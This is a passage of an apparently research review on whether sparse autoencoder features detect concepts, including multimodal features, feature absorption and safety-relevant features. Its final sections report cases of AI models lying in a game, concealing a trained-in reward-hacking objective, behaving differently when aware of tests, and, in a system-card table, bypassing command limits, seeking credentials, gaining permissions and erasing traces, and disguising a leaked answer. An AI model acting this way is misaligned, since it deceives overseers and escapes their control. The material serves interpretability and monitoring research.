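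*Line of Sight* reports a negative result for objects. It tested whether vectors could make LLaVA-NeXT describe a picture of one ImageNet class as if it showed another. Vectors made from pictures of the two classes worked well. For example, a vector for "pizza" made the model describe hay bales on a farm as an outdoor picnic. Vectors made from the class names did no better than random ones, whether taken from the model's output vocabulary or from its activations on the words.

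This doesn't directly contradict Gan and colleagues. Helping a model compare positions it already represents is a smaller change than replacing one object with another. The class-name vectors also didn't come from SAEs, so SAE directions might have done better. But SAE directions also failed to replace objects in the experiments with VISTA's ordinary projectors.

Steering too late in the network could explain part of the failure. In LLaVA-NeXT, steering worked best in the earlier layers. Setting every visual token to zero in those layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 had almost no effect on their coherence. A coherent description can still be wrong, so this doesn't prove that the model no longer uses the image after layer 12. Gan and colleagues blocked attention to visual tokens in PaliGemma 2 3B to find the layers that matter, and limited their search to layers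 5 to 20 of 26.

PaliGemma 2 3B is built on Gemma 2 2B, in which text-trained SAEs start to fit visual tokens well at around layer 18. If the same timing holds with a frozen Gemma, the SAE becomes reliable at about the layer where the model stops using those tokens. Steering there would have little effect, and steering earlier would use directions that don't yet fit. VISTA avoids this by making the tokens fit from the first layer. A late fit matters less for detection, since a feature can correctly identify an object even if later layers no longer use that token.

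### Dictionaries that have learned from pictures

VISTA changes the model to suit the dictionary. The alternative is to train a new SAE on activations from a model processing images. This SAE can reveal what a text-trained one would miss.

The SAEs in *Line of Sight* covered five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, from layer 8 to layer 24. Human raters separately described the text and the image patches on which a feature fired, and called the feature multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The proportion of multimodal features grew with depth, so a text-trained SAE is most likely to miss visual concepts in the earlier layers.

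Replacing LLaVA-NeXT's visual tokens with these SAEs' reconstructions only slightly lowered its accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks, but replacing the text tokens as well brought it close to chance. The paper attributes this to a probable mismatch in the text: the SAEs had learned from picture captions and simple instructions, while the benchmarks used complex multiple-choice questions. So an SAE can also fail on unfamiliar text, and adding images to its training doesn't help if the text becomes narrower.

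In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a larger SAE, with about 131,000 features, on layer 25 of a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3 8B. They had a bigger vision-language model label each feature from the five images that activated it most, with all but the active patches blacked out. Human checkers accepted 75% of a sample of these labels.

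Many of the features represented colours, shapes and patterns, and these often fired strongly across images. Zhang and colleagues point to them as a key difference from SAEs on language models. In a picture of cheerful emojis, a feature for happiness ranked only 78th, and many low-level features were also active. This matters because the matching test considers only the three strongest features. A text-trained SAE might lack features for visual texture, or might represent it with unrelated text features that outrank the one for happiness.

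Features learned and labeled from images don't necessarily have a strong effect on the model's output either. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a plain white picture, asked what it saw, and clamped 100 object features one at a time. The answer changed for only 11 of them, though steering may be harder on a blank picture than on one with objects in it.

In another example, the model wrongly said that a map showed Bolivia covering part of the Amazon Basin. Clamping a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs made the model rely on the map and stop making the claim. The team tried this feature because they were looking for ones that might draw the model's attention to text in the picture, but someone who read only the feature's label would not have predicted the effect.

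*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* gives the most direct comparison between text-trained SAEs and multimodal ones. It continues training a text-trained SAE on a multimodal model, then measures how far each feature's decoder direction has rotated. Features in early layers rotated more when the continued training included visual tokens than when it used only text. This is consistent with text-trained SAEs matching visual tokens poorly in early layers.

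For the rest of the analysis, the team used SAEs that had continued training only on the multimodal model's text tokens. They called a feature "adapted" if it was among the 25% whose directions changed most during that training and was also active on visual inputs. About 5% of features met both criteria in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5. Because the 25% cut-off was fixed, these shares don't estimate how much of the dictionary had gone out of date.

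To test what the features do, the team removed a feature's direction v, scaled to length 1, from the activations y at every text token:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v$$

Removing leading features for spatial relations lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 10 to 15 points, depending on the model, but barely changed accuracy on general questions about pictures. Removing random features lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. The team tested each spatial feature on the kind of question that activated it most, so the averages don't apply to spatial reasoning as a whole.

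They also compared the same features in PaliGemma 2 before and after the model's final stage of training on instructions. Removing a feature for "right side of" lowered performance by 2.1 points before that stage and 30.6 points after it. For ten spatial features, the effect roughly tripled on average. Much of these features' effect on spatial questions therefore seems to come from multimodal training, so a feature in a dictionary from the original language model could have the right label and still represent the relation poorly.

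The same paper finds features involved in reading text in images and in responding to unsafe requests. The unsafe requests came from VLSBench, where the words look harmless and the danger is clear only with the picture. Removing one feature per category from PaliGemma 2 reduced the rate of unsafe responses by 18 to 28 percentage points. However, removing some candidate features made the model produce nonsense instead of refusing, and the team had to filter those out. The method also requires examples of the danger in advance, because it finds features by comparing unsafe requests with ordinary ones.

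Some visual information may already be hard to recover by the time it reaches an SAE in the language model. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, connected DINOv2 to a frozen Vicuna language model through a sparse encoder shared by images and text. They tested how well they could recover various facts from the visual representation before and after the system adapted it for language. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 65.5% on spatial relations and from 66.6% to 59.8% on recognising objects. Counting and locating objects also became harder.

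Lower scores on these tests mean the information is harder to read, not that it is gone. When Shen and colleagues combined the original visual features with the adapted ones, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 13.7% to 9.1%. Without the original features, the share was 11.4%. A text-trained SAE reads only activations inside the language model, so it can miss details that the vision encoder represented clearly.

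## Does the same feature respond to discussion of a concept and to an instance of it?

Testing the second claim by Templeton and colleagues, that a feature can respond both to discussion of a concept and to instances of it, requires only text. For example, a feature that fires on articles about bribery might not fire on a letter that offers a bribe.

### Why one feature might cover both, and why it might not

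Suppose a contractor writes to a building inspector, mentioning that his villa is free in August and that his permit is due in July. The text might continue with the inspector's reply, a news report or a question about which law the letter breaks. A language model will predict all of these better if it represents the letter as a bribe. An article about bribery has many of the same likely continuations, such as words about officials, favours and prosecutions. If the early layers represent bribery with the same direction in both texts, the later layers can use the same weights for both, and an SAE needs only one feature.

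This works only if the model computes the fact at the token and layer that the SAE reads. The letter's tone is more useful than its legal category for predicting a polite closing line. SAE training also favors features that lower the loss most on average, and articles containing "bribe" and "corruption" are probably far more common than bribes that nobody names. A feature for that vocabulary would fire on nearly all discussion of bribery and never on the contractor's letter.

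Models can also apply a concept that they describe badly. *Beyond Prediction*, a 2026 study of how language models learn concepts from worked examples, reports that models classified new cases correctly 67% to 83% of the time when they answered directly, but only 50% to 63% of the time when the answers followed the rule that the model itself had stated. Models did much better when given the correct rule, so they were able to follow one. These results are about outputs, and a single internal direction could still underlie both recognising instances and stating the rule. But they make it less safe to assume that whatever a model uses to recognise instances of a concept is also what it uses to discuss them.

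### A matched-set test

To tell a feature for bribery from a feature for the vocabulary of bribery, one needs four kinds of text:

- Discussion, such as news articles, legal definitions and essays about bribery.
- Unnamed instances, such as letters in which someone offers a bribe without using words like "bribe" or "corruption".
- Look-alikes, which are the same letters with one change that removes the bribe. For example, the contractor offers his villa to an old friend who has no say over the permit.
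- Vocabulary without the concept, such as a manual on chainsaw kickback or a forum post about a corrupt file.

Each look-alike should differ from its instance as little as possible, so that format and topic can't explain a difference in firing. The two should also match in length, because researchers often count a feature as active on a text if it fires on any token, and a feature has more chances to fire in a long article than in a short letter.

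These are invented results for a feature labelled "bribery":

| Kind of text | Texts | Feature active | Rate | Share of the 20 strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 200 | 180 | 90% | 19 of 20 |
| Unnamed instances | 200 | 30 | 15% | 1 of 20 |
| Look-alikes | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0 |
| Vocabulary without the concept | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0 |

If discussion and instances both count as bribery, the feature's specificity is 210 out of 300, or 70%, and its sensitivity is 210 out of 400, or about 53%. The sensitivity figure is misleading because the feature catches 90% of the discussion but 15% of the bribes. If only actual bribes count, the specificity is 30 out of 300, or 10%.

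A person who labels the feature from its 20 strongest activations will see none of this. All 20 texts concern bribery, so the feature looks perfectly specific. One of them is a real bribe, so the feature also seems to cover both discussion and instances. The list leaves out the 170 letters on which the feature did not activate.

Stricter labelling doesn't solve the problem if it still starts from strong activations. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a census of 1,000 features in which a language model reads ten typical strong activations of each feature and judges whether a surface rule, such as an exact word or fixed phrase, is enough to explain them. This is a good way to catch features that only detect vocabulary, but a feature could pass and still miss most instances of the concept.

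For the matched-set test, researchers also have to choose the feature using discussion of the concept before they run the model on any instances, because a dictionary of millions of features will probably contain one that separates 200 letters from 200 others by chance. It also helps to train a linear probe at the same layer to tell instances from look-alikes. If the probe works on new letters and the feature doesn't, the layer contains information that the feature doesn't capture. If the probe fails too, the model may not have recognised the bribes.

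### Features that respond to cue words

The most thorough test of whether features detect vocabulary is about reasoning. Researchers have called some features "reasoning features" because they fire more on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But these solutions also contain many stock phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break down".

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish features that respond to reasoning from features that respond to phrases common in reasoning text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, across six open models, they compared 1,000 samples of reasoning text with 1,000 samples of general web text and kept the 100 features whose activations differed most. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread within the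 groups. The average d for the 100 features was between 0.675 and 1.043 in the main results, so these features separate the two kinds of text.

For each feature, the team then inserted into the web text a few words on which it fired most strongly. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active, though some of these effects were small. In the main results, the number of features showing a large effect (a d of at least 0.8) ranged from 23 to 66 out of 100. The team also tried several ways of inserting the words and classed each feature by its strongest result, which raises these numbers.

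Ma and colleagues looked more closely at 248 of the features that barely reacted to inserted words. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and then test that guess in two ways. Gemini wrote text without reasoning to activate the feature, and it paraphrased real reasoning to silence it. A feature counted as active only above half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples, and as silent only below a twentieth of that maximum. All 248 features failed both tests, activating on text without reasoning and going silent on paraphrased reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

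The paraphrases resemble unnamed instances, since they keep the reasoning without the usual wording. But Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three failures of each kind for each feature. This shows that failures exist but not how common they are, so a feature that responded to 95% of reasoning could still fail. Running the same procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show how strict the procedure is. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread across many features, which tests of single features can't rule out. The experiment didn't include discussion of reasoning, such as a chapter from a logic textbook.

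They also offer a mathematical account of why an SAE might prefer cue words. Suppose reasoning text produces an activation with two parts. One is a cue of strength a along a single direction. The other has typical size b and is spread at random over k − 1 further directions, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. Under a sparsity penalty λ, the cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The total squared strength that the features recover from the other part is, on average, at most

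$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, with a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue keeps a strength of 0.75. If the other part is spread over 16 directions, the features recover at most 48% of its squared strength. They recover at most 1.4% if it is spread over 100, because most of the pieces are too small to justify the penalty.

The calculation assumes that reasoning has no single direction. If it had one, an SAE could learn that direction as easily as the cue. For a concept without one, an SAE would probably have more trouble capturing instances than discussion, because two bribes can have very little wording in common, unlike two articles about bribery.

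### Silence on relevant text

Two months after Anthropic published its 2024 results, its researchers Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) returned to sensitivity in *Measuring Feature Sensitivity Using Dataset Filtering*, a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. To avoid writing test passages, they took 160,000 snippets of existing text, each 128 tokens long, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a concept was to each one. They then checked whether the feature fired anywhere in the most relevant snippets.

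They tried this with the four features that the original paper had used as its clearest examples. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared in too few snippets to give a result. The other three features, for brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not activate on most of the snippets that contained their concept, even some highly relevant ones. The brain-science feature missed a passage that Claude had rated 10, about proteins that stop nerve fibres growing through scar tissue. The transport feature missed an exchange about ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

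The last two passages, one about transport infrastructure and the other describing a tourist attraction, are close to instances of a concept that the text doesn't name, because neither uses the label's words. The passage about nerve fibres is clearly a discussion of neuroscience, so that feature failed even on the kind of text its label describes. The post doesn't score discussion and instances separately, and Claude considered both direct mentions and overall meaning in its ratings.

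When a feature missed instances of its concept, other features sometimes fired on them. One fired close to the word "brain" in places where the brain-science feature often didn't. Another, for the history of tourist attractions, fired on every snippet that Claude had rated 9 or 10 for that concept. But Turner and colleagues found this feature by ranking the whole dictionary on those same snippets, so its score may not hold up on new text. They concluded that the sensitivity of one feature doesn't show how well the SAE as a whole represents a concept. They also couldn't account for all the clear instances with combinations of interpretable features.

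These results look much worse than those of Tian and colleagues, who found that most features score well on sensitivity, but the two methods measure different things. Turner and colleagues started from a feature's label and looked for text that fits it. Tian and colleagues used passages modelled on those that already activate the feature, so an overly broad label could not lower the score. When they also gave the language model writing the passages an automatically written label, its passages became less likely to activate the feature. This suggests that many labels are broader than the features they describe. Someone who picks a feature by its label to watch for a danger faces the problem Turner and colleagues measured.

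Larger dictionaries make features somewhat less sensitive. In Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Their filters removed 51% of the sampled features from the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% from the largest, so the comparison leaves out most of the features in the large ones. If the trend also holds for the removed features, it is a problem for safety work, because a rare danger is more likely to have its own feature in a large dictionary, but that feature may miss more instances of the danger.

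### Feature absorption, step by step

One reason a general feature may not activate on an instance of its concept is that training favors having fewer active features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a deliberately simple concept, the first letter of a word. "Short" clearly starts with S, so if a feature for words starting with S doesn't activate on it, the feature has missed a real instance.

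In "A is for Absorption", Chanin et al. gave Gemma 2 2B lists of examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", ending with a word whose first letter the model had to supply, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did.

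In one SAE on layer 3, a feature seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81. It was silent on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. The team worked out what had happened in three steps:

1. They compared the two features' directions with the S probe. The "short" feature's cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.
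2. They set the "short" feature to zero. This reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than removing any other feature did.
3. They took the S-probe component out of the "short" feature's direction and repeated the removal. It no longer had a significant effect, so that component was what the model had been using.

The SAE loss explains why this happens. In a simplified version, let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short". Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Other S words produce the activation p, while "short" produces p + c. With every bias at zero, two different pairs of features can reconstruct both activations perfectly:

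| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder directions (S feature, "short" feature) | p, c | p − c, c |
| Decoder directions (S feature, "short" feature) | p, c | p, p + c |
| Strengths on other S words | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The absorbed version has a lower penalty on "short" and the same penalty on every other S word, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently, but it learned the pattern in the right-hand column when one occurred only together with another.

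They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts it, because a case counts only if the probe is right, all the main features for the letter are inactive, and one other feature clearly has the largest effect on the answer. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to a later token.

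First letters are very different from dangerous behaviour, but absorption requires only that a general concept is always present when a specific one is. "Security vulnerability" and "buffer overflow" have that relationship. An article can discuss vulnerabilities in general, but a flawed program always contains some particular flaw. With absorption, a general vulnerability feature would therefore tend to activate on general discussion but not on programs whose flaw has its own feature. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

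The remedy for absorption is to monitor the specific features along with the general one. Here, the feature for buffer overflows would still reveal the flaw. Absorption should matter less for new kinds of flaw, which have no feature yet, than for familiar ones. If a new flaw produces p + n, where n is at right angles to both p and c, the general feature's encoder p − c still gives 1 and the feature fires.

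The specific features may be hard to list in advance. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of text and found that how much the set of active features changed didn't match how much the meaning changed for a human reader. Two instances that seem almost the same to a person could therefore activate quite different features.

### Eyes in prose, in ASCII art and in code

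Some features fire on both descriptions and instances of a concept, and the best examples involve drawings made of text. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2025) had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII art, which builds pictures out of keyboard characters, and in SVG, a code format that draws shapes from coordinates. They removed every comment or description that might identify the picture, then looked at features from an SAE on a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5.

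One feature fired on the eyes in the two drawings and also on prose about eyes in several languages. In the SVG file, an eye is only a circle with a position, a size and a colour, so shared vocabulary can't explain the result.

The team also tested the feature on the same symbols and shapes outside a face. In ASCII art, where the eyes were @ signs, an @ activated the feature only after the lines above had begun to form a head. In SVG, a small circle activated it only if a larger circle for the face came before it. The feature was therefore responding to what the shape represented in the drawing.

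Features also fired on other look-alikes. The team ran a drawing of a dog, written as code, through a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a feature for mouths fired on the curves of the muzzle. When the team moved the code for those curves away from the code for the eyes, the feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar. In another dog, drawn by a person, the nose activated no nose features until the team moved the nose's line of code below the eyes. Before the move, the activation on the nose could not reflect the eyes, because they came later in the code. A feature may similarly fail to fire on a bribe if the text reveals who the recipient is only after the offer.

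The steering experiments are closer to what a safety team would have to do, because they started from prose. Researchers found features that fired on ordinary sentences about smiles or cats, then used them to steer Sonnet 4.5 while it drew a face in SVG. Subtracting a "smile" feature straightened the mouth at intermediate strength and turned it into a frown at higher strength. Adding a "cat" feature produced ears and whiskers. Features that make the model more likely to output a related word worked better than features that respond to the concept in the model's input.

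Tarng and colleagues published selected examples without firing rates, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the post like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The drawings mostly show concrete things such as eyes and cats, and the team leaves open whether features for more abstract qualities, such as artistic style, behave the same way. Eyes are an easy case because many SVG files name their parts, so the model has probably learned from many labelled drawings. If the training text only described a danger, the model would have no labelled instances of it to learn from.

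### The missing comparison

A search found no study that compares discussion of a concept with unnamed instances of it across many features. Such a study would not be expensive, because language models can write the matched texts, people can check a sample, and the Gemma Scope SAEs are public. It would need to include concepts that are easy to recognise without their names, such as eyes, and concepts that depend on people's intentions, such as bribery, because features might respond to instances of the first kind but not the second. The study would cover only text that a model reads, not the model's own behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it.

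## Do safety-relevant features fire when the model itself misbehaves?

A feature labelled "deception" can represent deception as a topic or the model's own deceptive conduct. A topic feature fires on text about deception, such as a report of a fraud trial, while a conduct feature fires when the model is deceiving someone, whatever the conversation is about. A model writing a crime novel for a user who asked for one has to represent lying at length but misleads nobody. A model that falsely tells a user it has run a software test is deceiving the user, even though the text isn't about deception.

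Feature labels tend to name topics because they are based on the text that activates a feature most strongly, and most text about deception describes someone else's. A feature can also respond both to discussion of deception and to deception by the model itself. Such a feature would detect the false claim about the test, but it would also fire throughout the novel, and someone would have to separate the real cases from the false alarms. Testing whether a feature detects conduct therefore requires comparing matched outputs from the model, some that misbehave without naming the misbehaviour and some that behave well in nearly the same words.

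### Lies in a game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether deception features fired while models lied to win a game in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected president. Each model played the leader and received an invented record of five rounds, along with demands from other players to name its party. The game had a rule against lying, but nobody enforced it.

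All 38 models lied at least once. The team ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and the prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the result doesn't show how often models lie unprompted. Testing features only requires clear lies, so this limitation matters less here.

The team searched a version of the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features for labels about deception, dishonesty and similar concepts. Four of the features they found did not fire on most of the lies. Their labels were "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

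Some of these features may have been correctly inactive. A feature for misinformation in the news shouldn't be expected to fire on a player's speech, and a bluff isn't obviously a betrayal when bluffing is part of the game. The secrecy feature's activity is hard to interpret because secret roles are central to the game. It might fire just as strongly on an honest player's speech, but the team didn't test this.

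DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report how many lies they examined or how often each feature fired. They call the model "Gemma 2 8B", although Google released Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They also tried examples from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its insider trading from its managers. The features mostly did not fire on these examples either, but Gemma was only reading another model's lies, so this tests whether the features respond to instances of deception, not whether they fire when the model itself deceives.

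In a second experiment, the team steered Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. They replaced the political parties with Snails and Slugs and adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features. Llama, playing the leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail even with deception features at their lowest setting. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked on a simpler concept.

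Turning down a deception feature changes nothing if the feature is already off during the lie, so this result is consistent with the features being inactive in Gemma. It is also consistent with a feature being active but having no effect on the lie. The team doesn't report which of the steered features were active.

Suppressing three features at once did sometimes prevent the lie, but it badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature labeled as people falling for tricks made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. So at least one feature with a label about deception can influence whether the model deceives, even if the usual lie doesn't depend on it.

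### Features picked from the behaviour

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more positive result when they ignored the labels. They used 149 prompts to tempt a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama to trade on inside information. They sorted the replies into those that made the trade, those that helped without trading, and refusals, then looked for the features whose average activity differed most between trades and refusals. These two groups formed separate clusters in plots of feature activity, both with SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and with SAEs for a 70-billion-parameter one.

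The leading labelled features were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A reply that places an order contains a quantity and a transaction, and a refusal may well mention regulation. So these features could separate the replies by format and topic without representing misconduct. Running the same prompts without the inside tip would help settle this, because the trades would then be lawful.

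*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a cleaner separation. In the study, a model received instructions to answer truthfully or deceptively about true and false statements. The analysis used the two SAE features at each layer that differed most between the two kinds of instruction. Those at layer 16 were active almost only under truthful instructions, while those at layer 32 responded strongly to deceptive ones. But an instruction to deceive is text about deception, so a feature that merely detected the instruction would show the same pattern, even if the model ignored the instruction and answered honestly.

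SAE features do retain some information about lying. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), classifiers that detect lies by Gemma 2 27B did about as well with SAE features as with ordinary activations, or slightly worse. But a classifier can combine many features, so this doesn't show that any single feature represents lying.

### A trained-in objective

The best-known success for SAEs in this area is an audit by Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. SAE features then helped auditors who didn't know the objective find it.

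An auditor can find a model's objective through a topic feature. Suppose a feature for biased reward models fires when a user asks for a recipe. This is a valuable clue, because the request has nothing to do with reward models. But neither this clue nor the auditors' success shows that the feature fires more on replies that exploit a bias than on replies that don't. Testing this would require running the feature on documents that describe the exploit, replies that carry it out, and similar replies that leave it out.

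Sheshadri and colleagues built a public replica of the model from Llama 3.3 70B and found an SAE feature associated with the exploiting behaviour. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a LessWrong post, examines the concealment using 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompts, in which one reply hides the objective and the other admits it. The author ran the replies through the replica, averaged the activations at layer 50 over each reply, and compared the resulting SAE features.

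The post reports 43 features that were more active on concealing replies, after a correction for testing 65,536 features at once. One of the five it lists has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the post's cut-off of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the count needs checking. With thousands of examples, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and the post doesn't report how well any feature distinguishes concealing replies from others.

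Of the two features the post describes, one fires on stock phrases in which an AI model describes itself, and the other fires on praise for the question followed by a vague answer. Both are plausible signs of evasion, but a search for labels about deception or lying would have missed them.

The post's controls suggest that much of the difference comes from wording. The author ran the same texts through the original Llama, which has no hidden objective:

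| Feature | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 0.0168 | About 0 |
| AI self-description | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| Praise and deflection | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |

The original model has no hidden objective, so half of the difference for the praise and deflection features must come from the text. The first feature is more interesting because it separated the replies only after training, even though the text was the same. That could reflect a representation of the hidden objective, but the SAE came from the original model and may fit the trained one less well.

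Even this feature may not track the model's own conduct. The published code feeds the model each finished reply without the question or the rest of the conversation, so the model is processing a concealing reply rather than generating one. The effect disappeared when the author averaged over whole conversations, though the shared prompt may have diluted it. A better test would give the model the whole conversation but average only over the tokens of its reply.

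In a set of 57,000 examples, the same features activated no differently on replies that exploited the reward model's biases than on replies that didn't. So they don't detect the behaviour that the model was trained to conceal, though they do detect something in its concealing replies.

### Awareness of being tested

Anthropic has also used SAE features to assess models before release. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, was the company's first to include such methods. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They then compared an early version with the final one to find the features whose activity had changed most.

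The team did this on several sets of scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, often called honeypots. Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most. On one set of 100 invented scenarios, "fake or suspicious content" had risen more than any other feature. The team measured activity on only the prompts in that set, so it couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being in a test.

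In ordinary text, this feature fires on false statements and made-up terms. An invented scenario is also fake content, so the feature may simply have been responding to that. A model could recognise that a text is artificial without recognising that it is being tested, though the first could easily lead to the second.

To test whether the features affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed ten of them one at a time, along with four directions calculated from pairs of contrasting prompts. Without suppression, Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested in over 80% of the 100 scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also raised misbehaviour, to at most 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features reduced mentions of tests by less and never caused misbehaviour, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation.

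The effect varied between scenarios. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

The features did much worse as predictors. The team took ten replies from an earlier version of the model to each of the 100 prompts and used the activity of four features to sort them. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. Steering had shown that suppressing the features can change behaviour, but the natural variation in their activity, which a monitor depends on, explained little of the model's behaviour.

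Anthropic chose these features after noticing that the model often talked about being tested. The method ranked features by how much they had changed, but people decided which ones to pursue. The top ten for the invented scenarios also included features for word fragments, colons in a data format and JavaScript code. The choice was reasonable, but it means that Anthropic already suspected the problem before looking at the features.

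### Unauthorised actions

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains the closest test of the original hope. This time the team chose most of the concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for each concept and used them to find matching SAE features. The team then added features that had stood out in earlier investigations.

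During post-training, they regularly sampled transcripts of the model at work and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

The uninteresting reasons included the model only reading about the concept, or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. So the features respond to topics as well as conduct, and Anthropic relies on a language model to tell the two apart. This is workable, but it makes the features a first filter, and the system's accuracy is limited by the language model that acts as the second.

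The team also used SAE features to study misbehaviour that it already knew about. These are the main cases from both kinds of work:

| What the model did | Some of the features that fired | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for files on how its task would be scored | Strategic manipulation | Features flagged the case |
| Got around a limit on running commands | Stealthy investigation, security bypass | Features flagged the case |
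| Emptied files because it had no tool to delete them | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing | Features flagged the case |
| Searched for credentials it hadn't been given | Data leaks, unsafe or risky code | Behaviour known first |
| Planned a way round a safety block | Evasion, secrecy, policy violation | Behaviour known first |
| Gained extra permissions and removed the traces | Malware, strategic manipulation, concealed actions | Behaviour known first |
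| Used an answer it had seen by accident and disguised this | Cheating, avoiding suspicion | Behaviour known first |

The first three cases are the strongest evidence so far that SAE features can identify the model's own conduct. They came from routine sampling, so nobody had chosen features to fit them. Anthropic says they are a few examples out of many.

The other four are weaker evidence. Hundreds of features can be active at a single token, and a transcript has thousands of tokens, so someone who already knows that the model hid something will probably find a feature about hiding among the active ones. Ruling this out would require a comparison with transcripts of the same tasks in which the model stayed within its limits. The team made this comparison for destructive actions, but reported it for directions representing emotions and character traits, not for SAE features.

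Two of the four cases include something like a built-in control. When the model planned its way around the safety block, features for secrecy and policy violation fired on a passage that mentioned neither. Testing whether features respond to instances of a concept requires such a passage, but the model had discussed the block shortly before, and the features may partly reflect that. In the leaked-answer case, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, which seems to have been an honest mistake. They became active once the model had seen the answer and started to disguise it. The features thus differed between an accident and a cover-up by the same model on the same task. But the model was also reasoning aloud about how to make its answer look plausible, so a person reading the transcript could have noticed the cover-up too.

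These results show that features can fire during misconduct, but not how often. Anthropic doesn't report how many bad transcripts the features missed, so their sensitivity is unknown. Their specificity is also unclear. If transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature flags about 1% of them by construction, even if the model never misbehaves, so twenty features could flag up to about 20%.

The team trained the SAE on a version of the model from post-training, so the SAE may also have learned from transcripts of the model at work. If so, the cases are still useful for monitoring, but they don't show that features learned from discussion alone fire on the behaviour itself.

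A feature that fires during misconduct doesn't necessarily promote it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the search for credentials while steering the feature for unsafe and risky code. Turning the feature down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the search, because the model refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, a moderate increase produced more misbehaviour and a larger one produced refusals. High activity might therefore mean that the model is about to misbehave or about to refuse, so monitoring would have to include what the model does next.

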